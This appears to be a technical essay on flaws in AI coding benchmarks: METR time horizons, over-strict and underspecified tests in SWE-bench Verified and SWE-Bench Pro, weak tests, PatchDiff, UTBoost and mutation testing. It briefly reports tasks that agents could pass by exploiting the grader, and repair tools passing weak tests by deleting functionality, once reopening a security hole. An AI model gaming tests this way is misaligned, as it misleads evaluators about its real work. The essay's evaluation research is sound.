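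False rejections on easy tasks can lengthen the estimated horizon rather than shorten it. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there count heavily. A failure that the curve gave a 0.1% probability lowers the log-likelihood, which the fit maximises, ten times as much as one it gave 50%. These failures therefore make the whole fitted curve shallower. For a very capable model, with few longer tasks to keep the other end of the curve low, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

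METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as passed. The change could only improve the model's results, yet it cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. METR treats the short-task failures as real mistakes, but a faulty test that produced the same failures would have the same effect. Only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in the 50% horizon, probably because its horizon was closest to the upper limit of the task suite.

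The fitted curve also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The AI systems found 2-minute and 30-minute tasks nearly equally difficult, and difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in human time, so a few misgraded tasks could change a horizon substantially.

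Horizons at higher reliability levels are far more sensitive to broken tasks. METR (2026), a January post by one of the original study's lead authors, explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require a grading error rate well below 1%. If 2% of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 98% of the time, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The post also estimates that the measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, more than METR had in its whole suite.

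### What METR has published about flawed tasks

When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its original suite and changed the definitions of 40 more, nearly a third in total. It also corrected human time estimates and added 73 tasks, bringing the total to 228. The removals and changes generally addressed confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that an agent could easily pass by exploiting the grader. These flaws can raise or lower scores, and METR did not give separate counts for each direction.

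The new suite changed some estimates substantially. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and random variation between runs. It repaired old tasks and added new ones at the same time, so readers can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from the repairs.

A few long tasks can greatly affect a model's estimated time horizon. In its March post, METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the recalculation excluded its high scores on the five RE-Bench tasks. METR believes those scores were legitimate, but if the grader had been wrong about them, errors on five tasks would have added several hours to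 the estimate.

METR's confidence intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. METR computes these intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. This shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite, but it cannot remove a shared bias. If a fifth of the long tasks are broken, about a fifth of those in a typical sample will be broken too.

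Trends over time may be more reliable than individual horizons, at least for some kinds of error. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, studied errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. Broken long tasks, however, can make progress look slower than it is, because they hold back strong models but barely affect weak ones, which would have failed anyway.

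By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Human scoring does not depend on hidden tests, but people also accept bad work and reject good work, so the formula for q still applies, with different values of α and β.

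## Underspecified tasks and over-strict tests: when correct code fails

False rejections, which β measures, often start with a mismatch between what the agent reads and what the tests check. A task is underspecified if its description omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. A test is over-strict if it requires an implementation detail that is not in the task description. The two faults overlap, and which label people choose often depends on whether they would rather fix the description or the tests.

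### The wording of a warning

scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning. Its TfidfVectorizer class turns documents into numbers that show how characteristic each word is of each document. One of its methods accepts an argument called copy, and a user noticed that the code ignores it and always behaves as though copy were False. The user's report became the task scikit-learn-14520 in the original SWE-bench. It is little more than two links to the relevant lines and a question about whether the user had missed something.

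The obvious fix is to pass the user's value on, so that copy does what its name suggests. The maintainers instead retired the argument and added a warning for anyone who still used it. The hidden test calls the method with copy=True and checks for a deprecation warning containing the words "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence about the argument's removal in version 0.24.

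A patch that makes `copy` work fails because it raises no deprecation warning, and a patch that words the warning differently also fails. In 2024, OpenAI used this task to explain why SWE-bench needed screening. It called the task nearly impossible because the developers had settled the wording in a discussion that the agent cannot see.

### The name of a helper function

pylint checks Python code for mistakes, and it comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In pylint-4551, a user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the optional labels that declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user gave an example in which an argument a had the type hint str, and wanted the diagram to show that a is a string.

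An agent can fix this by making pyreverse read the hint when it collects a class's attributes. The developer who fixed it put that step into a new function, get_annotation, and the new tests import the function by name:

    from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node

The description never mentions get_annotation. If the agent's code has no function with that name in that file, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests below it. The diagram may be exactly what the user wanted, but no test checks it. The old code also lacks the function, so this is the kind of error that the original SWE-bench team's filter for missing names was meant to catch. Neither that filter nor the annotators who later screened Verified removed the task.

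### Three bug reports and one description

SymPy's nthroot_mod function solves equations of the form xⁿ ≡ a (mod p), which means finding whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0 solves x⁵ ≡ 17² (mod 17), but nthroot_mod did not return it. The description of sympy-18199 consists only of this user's report.

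A correct fix adds a short check that returns 0 when p divides a. But the developer's pull request also closed two other issues and extended the function to non-prime values of p, which is a larger job. The equation x² ≡ 1 (mod p) has at most two roots when p is prime, but it has four when p is 15 (1, 4, 11 and 14). The usual method is to solve the equation separately for each prime power in the factorization of p and then combine the answers.

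The hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

### Tests that contradict the description

In some tasks, an agent fails because it follows the description. In pylint-4661, a user asked for pylint to stop storing data in a hidden folder in the home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data under ~/.local/share. The test expects the system's cache directory instead. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) report in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that none of the 30 best submissions to the public Verified leaderboard solves this task.

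*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that requires wrong behaviour. The developers of flipt, a project in SWE-Bench Pro, mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" work exactly like "is one of". They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark uses a test from before the fix. A correct program returns true for "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4", so it fails the test.

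### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

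OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Finding | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functionality missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
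| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

OpenAI used pylint-4551 as its example of a test that enforces an implementation detail, and sympy-18199 as its example of a test that checks for functionality missing from the task description. It originally called these "narrow" and "wide" tests. In its July audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI renamed the categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", so cases like sympy-18199 are now classed as a fault in the description instead of the tests.

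OpenAI chose to audit tasks that had given a strong model trouble, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is a minimum because the audit left out 362 of them.

If no honest patch could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, and the best model would already have been within three points of it. Scores could exceed that limit, however. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have occasionally passed some of the flawed ones. A model can also pass such tests by remembering the original fix.

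### An automatic search for over-strict tests

Having six engineers review every task is expensive. Aggarwal and Hu instead gave each task's description and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models had to imagine competent developers who work on the project but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix, and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They answered on a four-point scale:

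1. The tests check what the description states.
2. The tests add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error.
3. The tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message.
4. The tests depend on how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function.

Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task if both models gave it a 3 or a 4. On tasks whose quality was known from earlier audits and agents' results, this procedure flagged 89% of the over-strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The figure for Pro is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound on which to measure false alarms. The judging cost $94 in all.

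On average, the 30 leading Verified submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flags were most common among difficult tasks, covering 13% of the tasks that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes and 26 of the 45 (58%) that they expected to take more than an hour. Anthropic drew its hard subset from those 45 tasks. The average submission solved about 38% of the 45, but 68% of the 19 unflagged ones, and Anthropic's 50% cut-off lies between these two rates. Flagged tasks may also be harder for other reasons, so the entire gap in solve rates can't be attributed to the tests.

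To check whether overly strict tests had caused the failures, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements. They regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the fail-to-pass tests but broken nothing else. The loosened tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the reference solution and a set of patches that had passed before. Of the failed patches, 61% passed the loosened tests. One was for a Django login form that should limit username length. The original test required the program to store the limit as the number 255. The patch stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page.

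Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Opus loosen tests that neither model had flagged. 29% of the previously failing patches then passed, most of them from just five tasks. The difference between this result and the one for flagged tests supports the flags, though Opus both helped judge the tests and loosened them.

If every rescued patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound because some of the loosened tests accept incorrect patches. Their version of the pylint-4661 test, for example, would accept a patch that stored the data in /tmp/pylint, which is not what the user asked for.

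### What an engineer should be able to infer

Some task descriptions can reasonably omit details, because real requests are often vague and good engineers fill in the gaps by reading the surrounding code. A benchmark that spells everything out could therefore miss part of the skill it is supposed to measure.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark released in June 2026, illustrates this objection with two descriptions of the same feature, which lets the online catalogue Open Library fetch book data from Google Books. The SWE-Bench Pro description has 6,008 characters and includes about 39 names of functions, files and other pieces of code. Snorkel AI's description has 639 characters and no such names. Senior SWE-Bench's graders may also check practices that matter in a codebase but aren't in the instructions.

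This argument supports short descriptions better than it supports fixed tests. Snorkel AI itself combines its vague instructions with an agent that writes tests to suit each submitted solution. In ordinary work, people provide the same flexibility. If a developer raised the wrong warning in scikit-learn, a reviewer would leave a comment and the developer would change a line, whereas the benchmark would record a failure. The required wording itself came out of a discussion like this.

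In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI considered a task underspecified if the tests enforced something that an agent could not reasonably infer from nearby code and the project's conventions. Ambiguity that the agent could resolve this way was acceptable. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each repository so that they could distinguish the two cases.

All three earlier examples fail this standard, some more clearly than others. scikit-learn normally warns users for two releases before it removes a feature, so a diligent agent might predict a warning and even the version numbers in it, but not the exact sentence. The name get_annotation resembles get_visibility, which the same tests import, and OpenAI accepts that some models might guess it, but other names would work equally well. In the SymPy task, an agent could not have learned from the code that the developer had chosen to fix two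 more bugs at the same time.

It is harder to decide whether a test is over-strict when one choice is likely but not necessary. Aggarwal and Hu told their judges to count a test as over-strict if it rejects even one reasonable fix, even if most developers would have written a fix that passes. So the judges flagged four tasks that human annotators had cleared, over details such as the order of a list or the shape of an array. Nearly all the leading agents pass those tasks, so the strictness hardly affects scores. The judges also could not see the repositories, so they may have flagged details that existing code would settle.

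*SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a system for collecting coding tasks automatically, grades issue descriptions with a model that has access to the code. Issues that omit some details but still have a sensible interpretation get a middle grade, and only vague ones get the worst grade.

Human reviewers also struggle to determine which tasks are defective. In *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), two engineers checked 65 tasks for defects of any kind, including tests that were too weak. Each engineer found more than 40 defective tasks, but they agreed on only 40 of the 65 verdicts, which is little better than chance. After comparing notes, they agreed that 21 of the 25 disputed tasks were defective, usually because one engineer had noticed a problem that the other had missed. Much of the disagreement therefore came from overlooked defects rather than different standards for what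 counts as a defect.

### Repairing the description or the tests

Adding the missing requirement to a description shows whether its absence was the obstacle. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this when they revised the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. They required each description to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. They did not alter tests to suit descriptions, and they discarded tasks in which stating the requirement would have given away the solution. After one engineer repaired a task, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to write a passing solution from the new description.

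One repaired task comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for known vulnerabilities, and involves listing the applications installed on a Mac. The old description required names exactly as the Mac returned them, so when the Mac could not read an application's name, some agents used the name of its folder, Sample.app. The correct answer in the test was Sample, and no configuration had passed before the repair. Once the description included the instruction to remove the .app ending, all five systems the team compared solved the task.

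Dan and colleagues looked at 27 repaired descriptions in this way. Every earlier configuration had failed 18 of the tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. Higher scores alone don't prove that the old tasks were unfair, since a hint also helps an agent that should have worked out the answer without it. The content of the additions is better evidence, because most of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements supplied an exact value, piece of text, order or function signature that the tests already enforced.

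Longer descriptions can specify too much. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 random tasks and found that the added requirements often went far beyond what the tests needed. In a task from the email service Tutanota, Dan and colleagues found instructions telling the agent which block of error-handling code to change, and replaced them with a description of the correct behaviour. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) treats solving an original issue and solving an expanded specification as different conditions, and recommends that benchmarks report where added requirements came from and when they were added.

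Dobrovolskii and colleagues built a benchmark in 13 programming languages that other benchmarks rarely cover, such as Haskell and Kotlin, and used AI agents to repair flawed tasks. For 63 tasks, the repairs changed the tests but not the description, so the team could grade the same Claude Opus 5.5 patches with both the old and new tests. The success rate was 29.1% under the old tests and 67.2% under the new ones. If the new tests are always right, the old ones rejected at least 57% of the correct patches. An ordinary benchmark probably rejects a much smaller share, because the team deliberately kept repairable tasks that other benchmark builders would have thrown away.

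### Letting agents ask questions

A developer can also ask what an unclear request means. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Ambig-SWE* by having GPT-4o reduce the 500 Verified issues to vague summaries. Agents worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full text.

Asking questions raised success rates by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the score it achieved with full descriptions, while the weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B, recovered 54%. These results depended on instructions that required the models to ask questions. Without explicit prompting, the models almost never asked, and Qwen 3 Coder still asked nothing when told that its success depended on having all the details.

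*Ask or Assume?* (2026) uses a separate agent to detect missing information. On an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, this setup solved 69.4% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

Clarifying questions help an agent only when the user can answer them. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE had access to the original issue, the developers' comments on it and the files that needed changing, but not the hidden tests. It could supply an error message that the summary had left out, but not a function name that first appeared in the developer's fix.

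## Weak tests: when wrong code passes

Loosening an over-strict test makes false acceptances more likely, and many benchmark tests are already too loose. A low-coverage test checks so little of the requested behaviour that an incomplete or harmful patch can pass. Researchers first measured this problem in automatic program repair, which used tests to grade machine-written patches years before coding agents existed.

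### The precedent in program repair

GenProg, a prominent program repair system in 2012, starts from a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program until some version passes every test. That year, its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that result. Only 110 produced the right output on GenProg's own tests. The other 304 had passed because of faulty grading. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without signalling an error. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that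 crashed PHP could count as a success.

Of the 110 plausible patches, only 5 were correct, and they fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. Most of the others removed functionality. If only one test uses a broken feature, deleting the feature can make that test pass. In libtiff, GenProg deleted a faulty overflow check, which reopened an old security hole that let remote attackers run their own code.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair system that can only remove or bypass code, to show how weak the tests were. Kali found plausible (test-passing) patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. The team also reran GenProg with repaired test scripts and extra tests that caught its earlier wrong patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After the team added tests that caught those too, GenProg produced no patches.

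Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured how well such patches perform on tests not used to create them. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small programs from an introductory programming course. For each program, the instructor wrote one set of tests from the assignment, and the researchers independently generated another, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of a model solution. GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, searched for patches that passed the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the second set on those patches.

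For both tools, the median patch passed only 75% of the second, independent set of tests, even though the patches passed all of the instructor's. Patches were better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. The students' own fixes had the same weakness, and the tools did no worse.

Wang and colleagues say these older results may not apply directly to SWE-bench, because a repair tool can run the tests and keep searching until they pass, while a coding agent never sees the hidden tests.

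However, agents often write their own tests and revise their code until it passes them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment on 449 tasks, similar to the one by Smith and colleagues. Among patches that passed AI-generated tests, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After the models revised their patches using the generated tests, these shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Revision increased the number of Claude patches that passed both sets of tests from 179 to 187, but it increased the number that passed only the generated tests more, from 50 to 64.

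### Running the rest of a project's tests

SWE-bench skips the test files that the original pull request left unchanged, so a patch can break behaviour that those files check and still count as a success. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens, using SWE-bench Verified patches from the tools CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. The tools produced 877 plausible patches in 1,500 attempts.

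For each plausible patch, the researchers ran every available test file in the repository, first with the tool's patch and then with the gold patch. They looked for tests that passed with the gold patch and failed with the tool's. They reran those tests 20 times on the gold patch to remove flaky ones and ignored tests of coding style, such as a check for trailing spaces.

| Tool | Plausible patches | Patches that failed other developer tests | Original resolution rate | Corrected resolution rate |
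|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |
| All three | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 58.5% | 53.9% |

On average, the resolution rate fell by 4.5 percentage points. One of the 68 patches was CodeStory's solution to django-13279, a task that requires Django to save session data in an older format under a certain setting. The patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed a developer test of the function that reads the older format, apparently because that function could not decode what the patch had written. SWE-bench never ran that test because it was in a file that the original fix had not changed.

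This is strong evidence of error, because the project's developers wrote the tests for their own purposes and the gold patch passes them. The flaw is also easy to fix. Wang and colleagues recommend running all developer tests by default, except those that check only style.

### Generating tests that separate two patches

A project's full set of tests can still miss an error. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a wrong patch must behave differently from the gold patch in at least some situations. They built PatchDiff, a program that looks for those situations in five steps:

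1. It skips any patch that is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the developers' tests on both versions and traces the calls that lead from each test to a changed function. The first function in the trace that is not itself test code becomes a target. PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets, preferring those closest to the changed code.
3. For each target, it gives the language model GPT-4o mini both patches, the relevant code and examples of how existing tests reach the changed functions. The model compares the patches and writes tests intended to pass with one and fail with the other.
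4. If the tests don't separate the patches and some fail with both, the model gets two chances to repair them so that they pass with the gold patch.
5. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

One of the resulting tests exposed the faulty Point2D patch described earlier, from the task sympy-22714. The old code raises an error if this condition is true:

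    any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords)

With automatic evaluation off, im(a), the imaginary part of a coordinate, wrongly counts as true even for ordinary numbers. The gold patch replaces im(a) with "im(a).is_zero is False", while CodeStory's patch keeps the faulty condition but checks it only when evaluation is on. The versions treat two sample points as follows:

| Point | Automatic evaluation | Old code | CodeStory's patch | Gold patch |
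|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | On | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| (1, 2) | Off | Error (the reported bug) | Accepts | Accepts |
| (i, 1) | On | Error | Error | Error |
| (i, 1) | Off | Error | Accepts (wrong) | Error |

The two patches differ only in the fourth row, which PatchDiff's test checks and the benchmark's tests do not.

PatchDiff found a difference from the gold patch in 260 of the 877 plausible patches (29.6%). Of these, 215 had passed all the developer tests. But PatchDiff missed 23 of the 68 patches that failed those tests, so it also overlooks a substantial share of wrong patches.

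### Different behaviour is not always wrong

Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand to find out how many were wrong. They compared each patch with the issue, the gold patch and the results of both the developers' tests and the generated tests. They judged 22 patches (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%).

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as the Point2D patch did. Another six fixed only part of the problem. Three made harmful, unnecessary changes, such as a repeated line in Django that added duplicate items to a list. The last two contained plain coding mistakes, such as a reference to an error type that the code never defined.

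The undecided cases mostly involved details that the issue did not specify. In matplotlib-25311, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects in files, because pickle cannot store the figure's canvas, the object it is drawn on. CodeStory's patch removes the reference to the canvas before saving and leaves it empty when the figure is loaded. With the gold patch, the canvas is still accessible after loading. A test can easily detect this difference, but it isn't clear from the issue which behaviour the user needs.

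A patch can behave clearly differently from the gold patch and still be correct. In two of the four correct cases, the gold patch made a change unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the generated test used invalid inputs, for which the program has no defined behaviour. The gold patch can also be the weaker one. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) examined nine revised GPT-5.5 patches for Verified tasks. All nine passed a set of focused checks, while the gold patches missed some behaviours that the software supports.

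Program-repair researchers have had similar results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reviews a study of 638 Java patches in which generated tests flagged 16 patches that people had labelled correct. On closer inspection, ten of those patches were wrong and the other six flags were false alarms.

A lower score under stronger tests therefore does not by itself show that the old score was too high. If the patches stay the same, adding tests can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, whether or not the new tests are fair. Someone still has to decide whether the newly rejected patches are wrong. This step is easy to skip. For example, *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the PatchDiff study's 29.6% as the share of plausible patches that are incorrect, when it is the share that behave differently.

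The manual verdicts are also uncertain. One PatchDiff researcher made most of them and consulted a second in ambiguous cases. In an earlier study of 189 repair patches, each judged by five professional developers, all five agreed on only 118. A project's maintainers could settle some of the undecided cases, but they also consider qualities that tests don't measure, such as readability.

### From 77 patches to an estimate of inflation

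Wang and colleagues estimated the total number of wrong patches by assuming that the 260 contained the same proportion as the sample. They then added the 23 that only the developer tests had caught:

    260 × 22/77 + 23 ≈ 97 wrong patches
    97 / 877 ≈ 11% of plausible patches

The paper gives the effect on resolution rates as 6.2 percentage points in the abstract but 6.4 in the introduction and results. The published counts support the higher figure. Multiplying the paper's 11.0% by the average resolution rate of 58.5% gives 6.4 points, and dividing the 97 wrong patches by all 1,500 attempts gives 6.5.

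The uncertainty in the sample matters more than the choice between 6.2 and 6.4. Wang and colleagues put the margin of error for a sample of 77 at 9.4 percentage points, which gives an inflation of roughly 5 to 8 points. This range treats every undecided patch as correct. If all were wrong, the inflation would be about 18 points. The estimate also leaves out wrong patches that neither PatchDiff nor the developer tests detected, so 6.4 is probably too low.

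An older check by hand produced a similar rate. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 patches that GPT-4 had written for SWE-bench using SWE-agent, an agent program, and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests.

The 11% is u, the share of accepted patches that are wrong. Estimating α, the share of wrong patches that pass, also requires the number of wrong patches that failed. The three tools failed the tests in 623 attempts. If all of those attempts were wrong, α would be 97/(97 + 623), or about 13%. It would be higher if the tests had rejected some correct patches. With the same α and no correct patches rejected, a model that scores 80% would have a true success rate of about 77%, so the inflation would shrink to 3 points. But α can differ between models, and three tools from the 2024–25 leaderboard are a weak basis for predicting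 how often later agents' wrong patches will pass.

### UTBoost

PatchDiff writes tests for one patch, whereas *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to add tests to the benchmark itself, so that they apply to every later submission. GPT-4o identifies the files where new tests belong, then the functions or classes, then the lines, and writes the tests at an average cost of $1.60 per task. UTBoost runs them on the gold patch and on agents' patches that passed the original tests. When the results differ, two of the researchers review the case and agree on whether the original tests were too weak.

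One weak test came from seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the task was to make it handle missing data. The original test covered only data with values missing from both x and y. A patch from an IBM agent removed missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed. The patch passed the original test but failed when Yu and colleagues tried data with values missing only from x.

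They applied UTBoost to Verified and to SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from the original benchmark and focuses on self-contained bug fixes. They also repaired the parser, which reads individual test results from the harness's output.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with weak tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Passing patches on those tasks that the new tests rejected | 170 of 599 | 92 of 584 |
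| Passing patches that failed once the parser was repaired | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in total, each counted once | 176 | 169 |

The two totals add up to 345, the figure in the paper's abstract. Weak tests explain 262 of these patches. The other 83, all but six of them in Verified, were found only with the repaired parser. The existing tests had caught a fault in each of them, but the harness parsed the result incorrectly.

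The corrections changed some rankings but had little effect on most scores. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, and both fell to 53.6%. The 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard had 169 wrong patches in total, an average of fewer than four each, or about 0.75 percentage points. That is far below the 6.4 points in the PatchDiff study.

The difference probably comes more from the methods than from the agents. UTBoost adds tests to a task only after finding a patch that exposes a weakness in the existing tests, and it found such patches for only 26 Verified tasks. PatchDiff tailors its tests to each patch, and Wang and colleagues also ran the rest of the developers' tests and extrapolated from their sample. A low count from one method is therefore weak evidence that the remaining patches are correct.

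### Newer agents

In 2026, as part of the SWE-ABS project, Yu and colleagues reran the UTBoost tests on newer agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 77.8%, and the next three lost between 0.6 and 1.2 points. The 2024 leaders had lost similar amounts, so the weaknesses UTBoost found still let some wrong patches pass.

More demanding tests lower agents' scores further. The SWE-ABS tests, built partly using mutants, rejected 19.8% of 11,041 patches from 30 agents that had previously passed. Li and colleagues used related methods, which lowered the resolution rates of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0%.

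Some wrong patches pass even the strengthened tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) sampled 30 Django patches that had passed both the original Verified tests and the SWE-ABS tests, and reclassified three as wrong after review. For each of the three, it identified an input that the official fix handles, the patch does not, and neither set of tests includes.

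## Mutation testing as a check on benchmark tests

Examining agents' patches reveals only the gaps in the tests that those patches exploit. Mutation testing searches for gaps directly. A researcher takes a correct program, makes many small changes to it and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails. A mutant survives if every test passes, which suggests that the tests don't check whatever the change affected. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests kill.

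The method relies on what *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) called the coupling effect, the observation that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones. In 2026, two teams applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using language models to write both the mutants and new tests to kill them.

### Four mutants of a small function

This function, adapted from the course notes *Lecture 2*, returns the smaller of two numbers:

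    def smaller(a, b):
        if a < b:
            return a
        return b

The table shows four mutants and two tests. The right answer in both tests is 1.

| Mutant | Change | Test 1: smaller(1, 2) | Test 2: smaller(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "a < b" becomes "a > b" | Returns 2, killed | Returns 2, killed |
| B | Always returns b | Returns 2, killed | Returns 1, survives |
| C | Always returns a | Returns 1, survives | Returns 2, killed |
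| D | "a < b" becomes "a <= b" | Returns 1, survives | Returns 1, survives |

Test 1 alone kills A and B, for a mutation score of 50%. Adding test 2 kills C and raises the score to 75%.

No test can kill D, because it takes a different path from the original only when a and b are equal, and then both versions return the same value. D is an equivalent mutant, one that always behaves like the original program. Researchers try to exclude such mutants from the score, which here would make it 100%. Equivalence is obvious in a four-line function, but no procedure can decide it for every pair of programs, so somebody has to judge whether each surviving mutant is equivalent.

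Mutation testing is more demanding than code coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. A test that called smaller(1, 2) and smaller(2, 1) but did not check the results would cover every line but kill none of the four mutants.

### From artificial faults to real ones

Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect and on a second assumption, about programmers. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume that the programmer is competent and understands the task, so that even a program with a bug is "close" to a correct one. If both assumptions hold, small changes to a correct program resemble the mistakes that people make, and tests that catch the small changes will also catch most of the larger mistakes.

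*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked the coupling effect on 357 real bugs from five Java projects. For each bug, it compared sets of tests that differed only in a test that exposes the bug. Adding this test killed more mutants for 73% of the bugs.

Just and colleagues could not think of a suitable kind of small change for 63 of the remaining bugs. In 37 of these, the original developers had used a wrong algorithm. In another case, a program checked whether either of two whole numbers was zero by multiplying them and testing whether the product was zero. This check can fail when the product is too large for the computer to store in the space allotted, because the stored result can be zero even though neither number is.

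*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar figure from a study of 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For 70% of them, mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant in the faulty code, and the test that developers later added with their fix kills that mutant. The earlier tests already ran this code, so a coverage tool would not have flagged it.

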